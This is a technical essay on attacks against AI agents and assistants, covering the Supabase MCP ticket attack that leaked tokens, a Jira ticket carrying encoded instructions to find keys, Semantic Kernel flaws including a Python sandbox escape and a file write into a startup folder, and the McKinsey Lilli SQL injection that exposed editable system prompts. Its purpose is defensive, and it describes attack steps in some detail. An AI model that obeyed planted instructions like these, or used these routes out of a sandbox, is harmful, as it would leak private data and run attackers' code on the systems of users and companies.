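A few weeks before the demonstration, the programmer Simon Willison described the general pattern in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warned against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content, and the agent may fetch the private data and send it to the attacker.

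People often assemble the trifecta by accident when they connect tools from several sources to the same assistant. Willison noted that Supabase's MCP server provided all three parts by itself, as GitHub's had before it. GitHub's server could read issues that strangers had filed on public projects, access private projects, and publish the private material in proposed code changes.

In the Supabase case, the assistant leaked the tokens by writing them to a row in the same database. It contacted no outside address, so a firewall monitoring its outgoing traffic would have had nothing to block. For a database that customers use, "external communication" includes writing to any field that a customer can read.

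Removing any one element breaks the attack, and each has its own control.

| Element | In the demonstration | Control that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The `integration_tokens` table | A development database with invented data, or a role with no grant on the table |
| Untrusted content | The customer's message | A role that cannot read tables containing customers' text |
| A way out | The new message in the ticket | Read-only access, if no other tool can send data out |

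Read-only access is the easiest defense to set up. Supabase's documentation already recommended it in July 2025, and Willison agreed that it would have blocked the route this attack used to get the tokens out. He still saw "enormous risk" in a read-only connection. The assistant can still read the tokens, and a second tool that fetches web pages could send them to the attacker in a web address. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode.

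Untrusted content is harder to remove, because an assistant that summarises support tickets has to read them. Customers also write user names, delivery addresses and product reviews, and a later experiment on a ticket-selling site uses a planted event review. When a developer asks for last month's largest orders, the assistant may read an instruction that a stranger put in a delivery address.

The remaining option is to separate the private data from the untrusted text. Tansive's developer rebuilt the support system with different permissions for each kind of work. A support engineer's session can use only the ticket and message tables. An operations engineer's session can read the tokens but not the customers' messages. When the developer replayed the attack in a third kind of session, for app developers, the tool rejected the query for the tokens.

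Tansive's check parses each query and looks for the names of forbidden tables, so it could have gaps like those in the "read-only" tools described earlier. Tansive's developer acknowledges that PostgreSQL roles could enforce the same limits here, but chose a check outside the database because the same method also works for tools such as GitHub's, which have no PostgreSQL roles.

### A record can pass through several systems

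The attacker's text may pass through several business systems before a model reads it. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that security researchers at Zenity Labs published in August 2025. Many companies receive customers' emails in Zendesk, a support system, and automatically turn them into tickets in Jira, which developers use to track work. Zenity Labs sent a support request containing an encoded passage presented as an error value, and Cursor's assistant then read the resulting Jira ticket.

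The decoded passage blamed the error on a "rotten apple" in the code, defined an apple as a long string that starts with the letters "eyJ", and asked the assistant to find it and then check a certain web page. Many access tokens start with those letters, including Supabase's older keys. The passage did not mention passwords or keys, and a filter that searched for words such as "secret" or "token" would have found neither.

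An automatic process had turned a stranger's email into a ticket on the company's work list, so it looked like an internal record when the developer opened it. No step had checked whether a model could safely act on the text. To apply least privilege, the company would have to record where each ticket's text came from and limit what the assistant can do when it reads text from outside.

### Supabase's replies

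Soon after the demonstration, an engineer who works on Supabase's MCP server wrote that the company had changed the product a few weeks earlier. Its documentation now encouraged read-only mode, and the server wrapped every query result in a warning not to follow instructions in the data. The engineer reported that the published attacks had stopped working, even on weaker models, but called the changes mitigations and said that prompt injection in general remained unsolved. He promised finer permissions for access tokens, more documentation and possibly a model to detect attacks.

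He also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting vulnerabilities or answered its messages. A co-founder of General Analysis replied that the vulnerability was technically not the responsibility of Supabase's server. He attributed it to unchecked data in the prompt, models that cannot tell instructions from data, and Cursor's excessive access. The reply did not address the complaint about disclosure. If he was right about the causes, a private report would have given Supabase time to add safeguards and warn its users, but not to fix the underlying problem.

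Supabase was more self-critical in its September article. Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", it wrote that the warnings, and its experiments with models that screen for dangerous content, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. Its main advice was "Never connect AI agents directly to production data", where production data means the live database that holds real customers' data. It also advised developers to use a test database or disguised data, keep manual approval on, limit the available tools and log every query.

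Supabase explained why it had misjudged the danger. The explanation's author had first objected to how General Analysis set up the server, since no security team would have approved that set-up. But many of Supabase's users build software alone by giving instructions to a model, and they work directly on the live database, so the insecure set-up was normal for them.

The article promised further changes, including a "production mode" to restrict risky behavior around real customer data, support for running the MCP server in an isolated environment, access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a server that works through a project's existing permissions and row-level security. The last now exists as a separate MCP server, which developers can use to connect their own customers to an app.

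### Why a warning around the text is not a boundary

The wrapper puts a customer's message between two markers and adds instructions to treat everything between them as untrusted. The markers include a random identifier, so an attacker cannot easily forge a closing marker and make later text appear to be outside the untrusted section. But the attacker can still write a message intended to make the model ignore the instructions.

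Supabase's tests show that particular attacks failed on particular models, but an attacker can keep rewording a ticket. Willison points out that vendors of protective filters like to advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. Suppose each reworded ticket has an independent 5% chance of getting through. After 20 tickets, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may notice a run of strange tickets. Even so, filing a ticket takes almost no effort, and a stolen token may give the attacker access to another company's systems.

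No defence is perfect, but several partial ones together may be good enough, which is a good reason to keep the wrapper. It isn't a reason to give the assistant access to the tokens, because withholding the grant blocks every wording of the attack and has no downside if the task doesn't need that table.

Manual approval depends on the user's attention. Most applications that use MCP can ask the user to approve each tool call, and a developer who had asked for a list of tickets might well have been suspicious of a query on `integration_tokens`. Supabase recommends leaving approval on but expects users to tire of it, and it warns that part of a request may be off screen when they approve it.

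Supabase suggests a stricter design, CaMeL, to companies that run the whole application themselves. One model handles the untrusted data, and another, privileged model controls the actions. Developers discussing the demonstration online disagreed about a simpler two-model design, in which the first model reads tickets and sends short structured requests to a second model that can query the database. One argued that ordinary code between the two models could reject anything unexpected. Another objected that a request for "new tickets from this user" contains a user name, which the customer chose and could write as an instruction. He concluded that the check had to come between the second model and the database.

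### What the product does by default now

Supabase has since begun to host the MCP server itself. Without any options, the server's address gives the assistant access to every project in the developer's account, with SQL execution on and read-only mode off. Supabase recommends limiting the server to one project and read-only access, and says that its dashboard and documentation add both settings to the address. But the sample address in Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a copy of Supabase's documentation on Snap's cloud site, contains neither.

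Read-only mode now runs queries as a PostgreSQL user that cannot write, which is a stronger safeguard than checking the query's wording. The server has no option for using a role defined by the developer, such as `ticket_assistant`, so the ticket assistant would need a different connection. Supabase's June *Developer Update* (2026) announced a preview of temporary database access for developers, with a specific role and an expiry time. It also announced a ChatGPT integration that has 29 tools and can run SQL and change a database's structure.

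Supabase began to introduce the promised limits on access tokens on 10 August 2026, after about a year, and at first they did not work with the MCP server. Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* says that tokens from the dashboard are now limited by default, and the copy on Snap's site tells developers to give the MCP server such a token. Developers can still create a token with full access, which also covers any project they create or join later.

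The advice about live data has become less strict. One version of Supabase's documentation, which uses the support-ticket attack as an example, tells developers not to connect the server to production. The newer text on Snap's site allows this connection when a task requires production data, with read-only mode and access to a single project. For monitoring routines that run unattended, it advises developers to approve only read-only tools in advance, since nobody is there to approve each tool call.

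That version also asks for confirmation before the server runs SQL it recognises as destructive. The documentation describes this as a guardrail and warns that some applications answer confirmation requests automatically. The request would probably not have appeared in General Analysis's demonstration, where the assistant read one table and added a row to another without destroying anything.

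## Trusting the values a model passes to tools: two flaws in Semantic Kernel

A tool that accepts SQL gives the model a lot of freedom. A hotel search that accepts only a city name looks much safer, because the developer wrote the function and the model supplies only that value.

In such a form, the developer declares that `city` is a string, meaning a piece of text. The application can check that the model has supplied a string, but a line of program code would pass that check as easily as "Paris" would. The shop's `sales_total` function is easier to protect because its input is a date, and the code can reject anything that isn't a valid one. A developer could protect the hotel search similarly by accepting only cities in the hotel list.

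In May 2026, Microsoft published an account of two flaws its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents, which has over 27,000 stars on GitHub. In one, a city name was run as code. In the other, a file path let a script out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code that might be harmful. In both attacks, the model worked as designed, turning language into tool calls. Microsoft drew a general rule: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input."

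### From a city name to running code

To demonstrate CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built a hotel finder. It kept its records in a vector store, which saves each record with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program can find records similar to a request. Semantic Kernel's in-memory vector store holds the records inside the agent's process instead of in a separate database.

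When a user types "Find hotels in Paris", the model calls the function `search_hotels` with the city "Paris". The search plugin first discards hotels in other cities and then ranks the rest by similarity. For the first of these steps, Semantic Kernel pasted the city into a line of Python:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

A lambda is a small function without a name. This one takes a record, `x`, and returns true if its city is Paris. Semantic Kernel turned this text into a working function with `eval`, which runs text as Python code.

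An honest user could have broken this by looking for a hotel in L'Aquila, in central Italy. The filter would then read:

`lambda x: x.city == 'L'Aquila'`

Python reads the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so the city becomes "L". It then tries to parse the rest as code and reports an error. An attacker would choose text after the apostrophe that runs as code.

This is the same mistake as in classic SQL injection, and the same remedy works, which is to keep the value out of the code:

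```python
def in_city(record):
    return record.city == city
```

Here `city` is a variable that holds whatever the model sent. Python compares it with the record's city and never interprets it as code. A search for L'Aquila works, and if an attacker sends code instead of a city name, the search finds no hotels.

In SQL injection, the database account's permissions limit what the attacker's text can do. But the hotel filter ran as Python inside the agent's process, so injected code could use every file, key and network connection available to the agent. The researchers used a single prompt to open the Windows calculator on the machine running the hotel finder, a customary and harmless way to prove that an attacker could start any program. If the hotel finder had been running on a public website, the program would have started on the company's server.

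### Three checks that failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had added three checks in case someone put harmful code in a filter, but the researchers' prompt got past all of them.

The checks began with a parser, which turned the text into a syntax tree before Python ran it. For the Paris filter, the tree looks roughly like this:

```
Lambda (x)
  Comparison (==)
    Attribute: city
      Name: x
    Fixed value: 'Paris'
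```

One check required the whole text to be a single lambda. This ruled out class definitions and import statements, which Python programs normally use to load libraries. But the body of a lambda can be any expression, including a long chain of function calls. The researchers put their code in the body, so the text was still a single lambda.

Another check searched the tree for names on a blocklist, such as `eval`, `exec` and `open`. The list lacked several names that the researchers used to find Python's import machinery, load a library and run an operating-system command. The search also covered only two kinds of node, names and attributes (the part after the dot in `x.city`). Python code can sometimes reach a forbidden item by writing its name as ordinary text inside square brackets, which the check did not examine. The researchers noticed this gap but did not need to use it.

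As a last precaution, Python ran the filter without its built-in functions, so that any harmful code that slipped through could not call `open` to read a file. The researchers' code got around this by using the link that every Python value has to its class, which defines what kind of value it is. The code started from an empty tuple (a type of list), moved up to the class from which all others descend, and came back down to a class that can import libraries. This worked because the dangerous operations were still in the program's memory, even though their usual names were hidden.

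This is a known route. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a similar one in an agent that passed the model's reply to the template engine Jinja2, and they call it a standard sandbox escape. In that case, the code started from an empty string instead of a tuple.

### Why the fix lists what a filter may contain

Version 1.39.4 of the Python package replaced these checks with four layers:

- Every node in the syntax tree must be of a permitted kind, such as a comparison, a logical "and" or "or", arithmetic or a fixed value.
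- A filter may call only functions on a list of safe ones.
- The only name that may stand by itself is the lambda's own parameter, `x`, so a filter cannot refer to other parts of the program.
- A blocklist forbids the attributes that lead from a value to its class and on to other classes.

The first three are allow-lists. A blocklist of names is safe only if the developers think of everything dangerous in Python and in every library the program has loaded. An attacker needs only one thing they missed, and a new version of a library can introduce more. Python's grammar has about thirty kinds of syntax-tree node for expressions, and a hotel filter needs only a few.

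Omissions from an allow-list are also easier to notice than omissions from a blocklist. If the developers leave a harmless construct off an allow-list, a user whose search fails will complain, but a dangerous name missing from a blocklist causes no visible problem until an attacker finds it.

The new rules reject the researchers' code because it calls functions that are not on the list. Semantic Kernel does not have to recognise the attack or work out what those calls would do.

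The blocklist of attributes is the weakest layer. A filter must be able to read `x.city`, so the developers could not forbid all attributes. A stricter rule would permit only the fields that the application's developer has defined for the records. An attacker who found an attribute missing from the blocklist would still have to call a function to do anything with it, and the list of permitted calls would probably stop him. The public notices are less reassuring about the fix. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to a code change that blocks "dangerous attribute names", which sounds like a longer version of the list that had failed.

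None of the four layers, as Microsoft describes them, stops a value from closing its own quotation marks, so an attacker might still be able to add a comparison that is always true and match every record. This does no harm in a hotel search, but it would if the filter were meant to separate one customer's records from another's. The Lisbon researchers' SQL filter, which let through any SELECT, had the same limitation. Keeping the value out of the code, as `in_city` does, would prevent both the attack on the machine and the tampering with the search.

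### A download function offered to the model by mistake

Some agents need to run code that the model has written, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Semantic Kernel's `SessionsPythonPlugin` sends this code to a sandbox in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where each session has its own file system. The code cannot access the host, the machine running the agent. In CVE-2026-25592, a harmful file reached the host even though the sandbox isolated the code as intended.

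The sandbox needs the spreadsheet and the user needs the result, so the plugin has functions that upload files to the sandbox and download files from it. These functions run on the host, with the agent's permissions.

In the version of Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, developers offer a function to the model by writing an annotation above it. In simplified form, the download function began like this:

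```csharp
[KernelFunction]
Task DownloadFileAsync(string remoteFileName, string localFilePath)
```

The annotation in the first line was a mistake. It made the function available to the model as a tool, along with a description of its inputs. One of those inputs, `localFilePath`, determined where on the host the function saved the file. The function did not check the path, perhaps because its developers expected only trusted code to supply one.

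With this function available, an attacker could get a program onto the host in three steps.

1. An injected instruction makes the model use the plugin's ordinary code-running tool to create a script in the sandbox. The script can do no harm to the host from there.
2. Another instruction makes the model call `DownloadFileAsync`, with the host's Windows startup folder as the destination. The function fetches the script and saves it there.
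3. Windows runs the contents of that folder when the user next signs in, so the script runs on the host.

The attacker only has to write a file where another program will later run it, as with the PHP file that MySQL could be made to write into a web server's folder. He does not have to break the sandbox's isolation or run a command on the host. The startup folder would be useless to him on a Linux server or under an account that nobody signs in to, but he might be able to overwrite the agent's own program or a settings file if the account's permissions allow it.

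The upload function had the reverse flaw in both the .NET and Python versions. It accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could make the agent copy a private key or a file of passwords into the sandbox, where the attacker's code could read it.

Microsoft removed the annotation in version 1.71.0, so the model can no longer call the download function, which is enough to stop the attack. The application's own code can still call the function, so Microsoft also added a check that the path is in a permitted folder, and similar optional checks for uploads.

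Other developers can look for the same mistake by comparing the tools their framework sends to the model with the ones they meant to offer. An automated test can repeat the comparison before every release. Least privilege also helps, because an attacker has fewer places to put a script if the agent's account cannot write to startup folders or to the agent's own program files.

### Checking where a path leads

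For developers who could not upgrade at once, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), the flaw's official record, suggested a function invocation filter, which is code that Semantic Kernel runs before each tool call. The filter would reject any path not on an allow-list, though it is easy to make mistakes when comparing paths with the list.

Suppose the shop's agent may save reports only in the folder `/srv/agent/reports`. A path can contain `..`, which means "go up one folder", so its text may not show where it leads. The check must first resolve the path, meaning that it works out the full location, and then compare the result with the permitted folder. In Python, it could look like this:

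```python
from pathlib import Path

ALLOWED = Path("/srv/agent/reports").resolve()

def safe_path(name):
    target = (ALLOWED / name).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(ALLOWED):
        raise ValueError("outside the permitted folder")
    return target
```

The call to `resolve` removes every `..` and follows symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another location. Then `is_relative_to` compares the two paths folder by folder. The application should write to the resolved path that the function returns, not to the model's original text, so that it uses the same path it checked.

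The table compares this check with a simpler one, which resolves the path but then asks only whether its text begins with `/srv/agent/reports`.

| Value from the model | Resolved path | Simpler check | Folder-by-folder check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `july.csv` | `/srv/agent/reports/july.csv` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `../settings.json` | `/srv/agent/settings.json` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `/srv/agent/settings.json` | `/srv/agent/settings.json` | Rejects | Rejects |
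| `../reports-private/pay.csv` | `/srv/agent/reports-private/pay.csv` | Accepts | Rejects |

The simpler check accepts the payroll file because the name of its folder also begins with "reports". Adding a slash to the end of the permitted folder's name would correct this, since `/srv/agent/reports-private` does not begin with `/srv/agent/reports/`. The slash does not help if the check compares the text before resolving the path. For example, `/srv/agent/reports/../settings.json` begins with the permitted folder's name but resolves to `/srv/agent/settings.json`, which is outside that folder.

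Even security advice can contain this error. *The Orchestration Trust Gap* (Ponte, 2026) offers developers a ready-made filter for Semantic Kernel, which correctly resolves the path and passes the resolved version to the tool. But by default, it only checks whether the path begins with a folder name that has no closing separator, so a neighbouring folder called `appdata-old` would pass as `appdata`. The filter also examines only functions whose names are on a list, which includes `DownloadToFileAsync` but not `DownloadFileAsync`, the function at fault in CVE-2026-25592. It would therefore have let the original attack through without checking the path.

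Ponte says he found six ways around Microsoft's patch, but the evidence is weak. He tested them on .NET versions 1.47.0 and 1.48.0, which predate the fix in 1.71.0. The code he presents as the patch searches arguments for dots and slashes, while Microsoft says its fix removes the annotation and resolves the path. He also describes a recording in which a model overwrites an application's source file on version 1.74.0, which has the fix. But a model can do this with any file-writing tool that lacks a path check, including one the application's developer wrote.

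One of his six methods is still a useful warning that filters inspecting only string arguments can miss a path inside a list or another structure. A safer filter rejects any value of an unexpected type.

According to Ponte, Microsoft closed his report as developer error, saying the framework is not responsible for cleaning a tool's inputs. This is reasonable for a tool that the application's developer wrote, because only the developer knows which folder it should use. It would be a poor defence of the two flaws Microsoft describes, where a developer could be vulnerable just by using a built-in component. A framework can also choose safer defaults. For example, Ponte lists a spring 2026 change that, according to its title, makes another Semantic Kernel plugin, for documents, deny access to directories by default.

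Microsoft's own check is also limited because it uses the .NET function `Path.GetFullPath`, which removes `..` but does not follow symbolic links. A link in the permitted folder could therefore lead outside it, though an attacker would first need a way to create the link.

A correct check also does not make every file in the permitted folder safe to overwrite. The folder should contain only data, not files that the machine runs. Where possible, the application should generate the file name so that the model does not supply a path.

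### Who was exposed

Neither flaw affected every agent built with Semantic Kernel. The filter flaw required the search plugin, in its default configuration, with the in-memory store. MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) advises against using that store in production, which may have protected some public systems. The file-transfer flaw required the plugin for running Python in a sandbox. In both cases, an attacker also needed a way to get instructions to the model.

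| | Filter flaw | File-transfer flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-26030 | CVE-2026-25592 |
| Versions at risk | Python package before 1.39.4 | .NET version before 1.71.0 |
| Component in use | Search plugin with the in-memory store and default settings | `SessionsPythonPlugin` |
| Record published | 19 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 |
| Result | Code runs in the agent's process | Script saved on the host, which runs it later |

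Both flaws have a severity score of 10 out of 10 in MITRE's records. The score reflects how much damage an attack could do and how easy it is to carry out, not how many applications meet the conditions.

Sources disagree about which versions the file-transfer flaw affects. Lutra Security's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), an early copy of the flaw's record, gives 1.70.0 as the fixed version. The official record now lists 1.71.0, so a company that upgraded on the first day and has not upgraded since should check its version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) describes the flaw as a .NET problem but lists Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. Microsoft does not list Python as affected, but it says the unsafe upload function existed there too, which may explain OSV's entry. Python users who install 1.39.4 or later are past both limits.

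Researchers found both flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" for both, but this is weak reassurance because it made each assessment within three days of the record's publication. Microsoft also did not report any attacks in its account three months later.

Attackers did have some opportunity to learn of the filter flaw before most users knew they should upgrade. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, Microsoft released the fix on 10 February, nine days before the public record appeared, and anyone who studied the changes in the new version could have found the weakness.

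Upgrading also does not show whether someone attacked an agent earlier. Microsoft advises companies to examine the whole period in which they ran a vulnerable version. Signs of an attack appear on the host, where the agent's process may start a command line, make unexpected outgoing connections or put scripts in a startup folder. Microsoft published search queries for finding these signs. If a company finds any, it should treat the machine as compromised and replace every password and token that the agent could reach. Microsoft also released the vulnerable hotel finder as an exercise in which players try to open the calculator through a chat message.

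### Similar flaws in other frameworks

Microsoft presented its account as the start of a series and promised that the next post would cover other companies' frameworks. That post, published in June 2026, instead covered AutoJack, an attack on another Microsoft product, AutoGen Studio. In November, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned training data or model files can make coding agents run harmful code, which is a different problem from a framework that trusts a tool's inputs.

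At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented a year of work on six other frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK. *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports eleven vulnerabilities in them, while Claroty, which interviewed Tal on its podcast, reports a dozen. Like Microsoft, Porat and Tal blame the framework rather than the model's susceptibility to prompt injection.

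A sandbox also failed to contain an attack in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents. SecurityWeek's *CrewAI Vulnerabilities Expose Devices to Hacking* reports four flaws that Porat found there. All four depend on a tool that is supposed to run Python safely inside a container, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. An attacker who can influence the agent through prompt injection can combine the flaws to escape the sandbox and run their own code.

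## Relying on secrecy: McKinsey's Lilli and other assistants with hidden endpoints

In all the attacks so far, a model read an attacker's text and then wrote a query or called a tool. But a chatbot's web page also sends requests to addresses on a server, called endpoints, and anyone who learns these addresses can send requests too. Developers sometimes leave an endpoint without a login because no page links to it and they assume outsiders won't know it exists.

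This is security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing an address, name or design instead of using a check that still works when they do. Cryptographers rejected this approach long ago. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret, because an army can change a stolen key far more easily than it can replace a cipher that every unit uses.

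Even a long, random web address is a poor substitute for a key, because people and programs don't protect addresses the way they protect keys. Addresses end up in page code, browser histories, server logs, manuals and forwarded emails. Often all users share the same address, so a company can't withdraw it from one person or use it to tell who sent a request.

Secrecy still has some value. MITRE's *CWE-656*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth" because it makes more work for an attacker, but calls relying on it as the main protection a significant risk. A developer can test which role secrecy plays in a particular system by imagining that an attacker has the complete documentation. It would only save him time if every endpoint checks who is asking, but would let him in if any endpoint doesn't.

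### From public documentation to Lilli's database

Lilli is the internal AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, whose staff use it to search and ask questions about more than 100,000 company documents. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, had its AI agent attack Lilli without a password or inside knowledge. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes the next two hours.

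1. The agent found Lilli's API documentation on the public internet. This is a reference for programmers that lists each endpoint and the inputs it accepts. It covered more than 200 endpoints, of which 22 required no login.
2. One of the 22 saved users' searches to the database. It accepted them as JSON, a common format in which each value has a field name. The application handled the values safely but pasted the field names straight into its SQL.
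3. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names it had sent, which showed that the names were reaching the SQL. It made fifteen further attempts, learning a little more about the query from each error, until real data came back.
4. The agent combined this SQL injection with a second flaw, a lookup that did not check ownership, and read individual employees' search histories.
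5. The agent also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model, including Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that an application gives a model before any conversation. Lilli kept these prompts in the same database, and the injection could write to it as well as read from it.

Nobody sent Lilli's model an instruction at any point, so the attack needed no prompt injection.

CodeWall does not explain why 22 endpoints had no login. The developers may have expected only Lilli's own pages to call them, or may have forgotten to require a login. On 2 March, a day after CodeWall reported the flaws, McKinsey closed all the endpoints that lacked a login and blocked public access to the documentation. The endpoints had to be closed because, even without the documentation, an attacker can read addresses from the code of a web page or guess likely names, such as those of the administrative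 routes in TicketOracle, the test application in the next section.

### Why safe handling of the values left the names exposed

CodeWall has not published its requests, so the following is a simplified illustration of the mistake. Suppose that a search page sends this to the server:

```json
{"search_text": "steel prices", "language": "en"}
```

The application uses the field names as column names and builds this statement:

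```sql
INSERT INTO searches (search_text, language) VALUES ($1, $2);
```

The placeholders `$1` and `$2` protect the values, as in any parameterised query. But the names in the first pair of brackets also came from the request, so an attacker can replace the names that the search page sends with any text, and that text becomes part of the SQL.

More placeholders would not help. A database works out a statement's structure, including its table and columns, before it fills in the values, so a placeholder cannot stand for a column. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, cites OWASP's guidance that the protection for values does not extend to table names, column names or sort order. D'Angelo co-founded Promptfoo, which makes testing tools for AI applications.

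The remedy is an allow-list of names:

```python
ALLOWED = {"search_text", "language"}

if not set(fields) <= ALLOWED:
    raise ValueError("unknown field")
```

Here `fields` holds the JSON the server received. If the JSON contains any name not on the list, the application rejects the request before it builds any SQL.

Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also ran ZAP, a widely used web application scanner, which did not find it either. Scanners mostly put their test inputs into values. Tenable's *Research Advisories* list the same mistake in Chatwoot, a customer-support program, which allowed SQL injection through the name of a custom attribute (CVE-2026-44706).

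According to Price, the agent used about $20 of model time. Almost anyone with a similar agent could therefore have found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for two years, and companies will probably be less able to count on nobody looking at an obscure endpoint.

### A database flaw that controls the model

An attacker who can edit the system prompt can rewrite the developer's instructions directly, rather than having to get the model to ignore them, as in the Lisbon study. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would follow the altered prompt, because it couldn't tell that the developer hadn't written it.

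CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten Lilli's prompts with one SQL statement in one web request. It says the changes could have made Lilli give subtly wrong financial advice, include confidential material in answers that consultants might paste into documents for clients, or drop its rules about what to refuse. CodeWall does not say that it changed any prompt.

It does say that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". The commentary *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* points out that this is too sweeping, because a database can log every change and a company can keep earlier versions of its prompts. Neither McKinsey nor CodeWall has said publicly whether Lilli had either safeguard.

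Least privilege could have kept the flaw small. An endpoint that saves searches only has to add rows to one table:

```sql
CREATE ROLE search_logger LOGIN;
GRANT INSERT ON searches TO search_logger;
```

If the endpoint had connected with a role like this, an attacker could still have filled the table with junk data, but PostgreSQL would have blocked them from reading the chat messages or changing the prompts, even with the faulty handling of field names.

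D'Angelo also advises developers to check whether they keep prompts, retrieval rules and access settings as ordinary database rows that the application can change. Developers could instead store prompts in files that go through the same review as program code, or in a separate table that the public-facing application can read but not write. Both options make prompts slower to change, which is probably why teams put them in an editable table.

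### How much CodeWall showed

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says that the firm fixed it within hours. Its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

CodeWall's figures suggest a much larger exposure, with 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts among the data open to its agent. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* considers the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall published no screenshots or sample requests, and that CodeWall mixes up the data its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. The 46.5 million might be a row count reported by the database. The commentary also doubts the two-hour timeline, because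 this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly.

According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that CodeWall's agent had accessed only file names, and that McKinsey stored the files themselves elsewhere. CodeWall writes that there were also direct download addresses for anyone who knew where to look. If those addresses worked without a login, secrecy was the only protection for the files too, but CodeWall does not say whether it tried one.

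The two companies' accounts conflict less than they appear to. McKinsey's finding is about actual access to client information, while most of CodeWall's numbers cover data that somebody could have accessed. The first real record CodeWall mentions is an employee's identifier, which is not client information. Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended CodeWall's article before agreeing on a publication date. If so, CodeWall is unlikely to have invented its claims outright, although McKinsey has not endorsed the figures.

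Whether CodeWall had permission is a separate dispute. Price argues that McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities amounted to explicit authorisation, but the commentary notes that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli. CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because of the policy, so companies that publish one would do well to name the systems it covers.

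### The debug page

The news about Lilli prompted researchers Rehme, Piontek and Marx at Security Research Labs, a consultancy that also sells security tests, to examine another large organisation's public AI assistant. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, they do not name the organisation, but they describe a series of steps that "required essentially no skill".

They began with the JavaScript code that the assistant's web page sends to every visitor's browser. The code contained the backend's address, which is normal. A browser needs a backend's address to send it requests, so the address can never be much of a secret.

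The backend used Django, a Python web framework, and someone had left its debug mode on. In this mode, Django answers an unexpected error with a detailed page to help the developer find the cause. The researchers got such a page by sending one malformed request without logging in. It listed every route on the backend, including undocumented ones. It also contained the assistant's system prompt and the administrator's user name and password, which the server kept in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program).

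To hide secrets on this page, Django blanks out settings whose names contain certain words, such as PASS, KEY or SECRET. The setting that held the password was named `ADMIN_USER_PWD`, which contains none of these words, and that may be why the researchers could read it. They add that they could also have found the password in Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords.

They used these credentials to log in to Django's administration page, where they could read every conversation and uploaded file, change or delete accounts, and alter the assistant's configuration. As with Lilli, an ordinary web flaw gave outsiders control over the model's behavior.

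The administration page also displayed users' identity tokens in plain text. When an employee signed in through Microsoft Entra ID, the organisation's login service, the assistant received a token that let it request information from Microsoft on the employee's behalf. The researchers decoded one of these tokens and found that it could be used to read the full profile of any of the organisation's millions of accounts, including those of former staff. They confirmed this with a sample request and reported the problem, which the organisation has since fixed.

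A different control would have stopped them at every step after the first.

| What they obtained | What would have stopped them |
|---|---|
| Backend address | Nothing, because the browser needs it |
| Debug page with credentials | Turning debug mode off on public servers |
| Administrator's access | A second login factor, such as a code from a phone |
| Employees' tokens | Encrypting the tokens, or discarding them after login |
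| Profiles of all staff | A token limited to the signed-in employee's own profile |

The last row concerns least privilege. An assistant that greets users by name needs access only to each user's own profile. Rehme and colleagues note that AI assistants tend to collect powerful credentials because they are meant to reach people's documents, calendars and identity systems. Some of that access is legitimate, but it makes a leaked settings page more damaging than one from an ordinary website.

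This attack needed no prompt injection either. A company could have spent months testing how its model responds to hostile messages without finding any of these faults.

### Identifiers that work as passwords

The order-number chatbot from the first section involved some secrecy, since customers normally know only their own order numbers. Security researcher Sumit Shah reported the case in November 2025. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that each number consisted of three fixed letters and six digits, and that the chatbot didn't limit how many numbers someone could ask about.

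There are 1,000,000 possible six-digit numbers. The chatbot answered questions about several orders at once. An attacker who asked about ten orders every five seconds would need 100,000 questions and would finish in just under six days. He could go faster by running several conversations at the same time.

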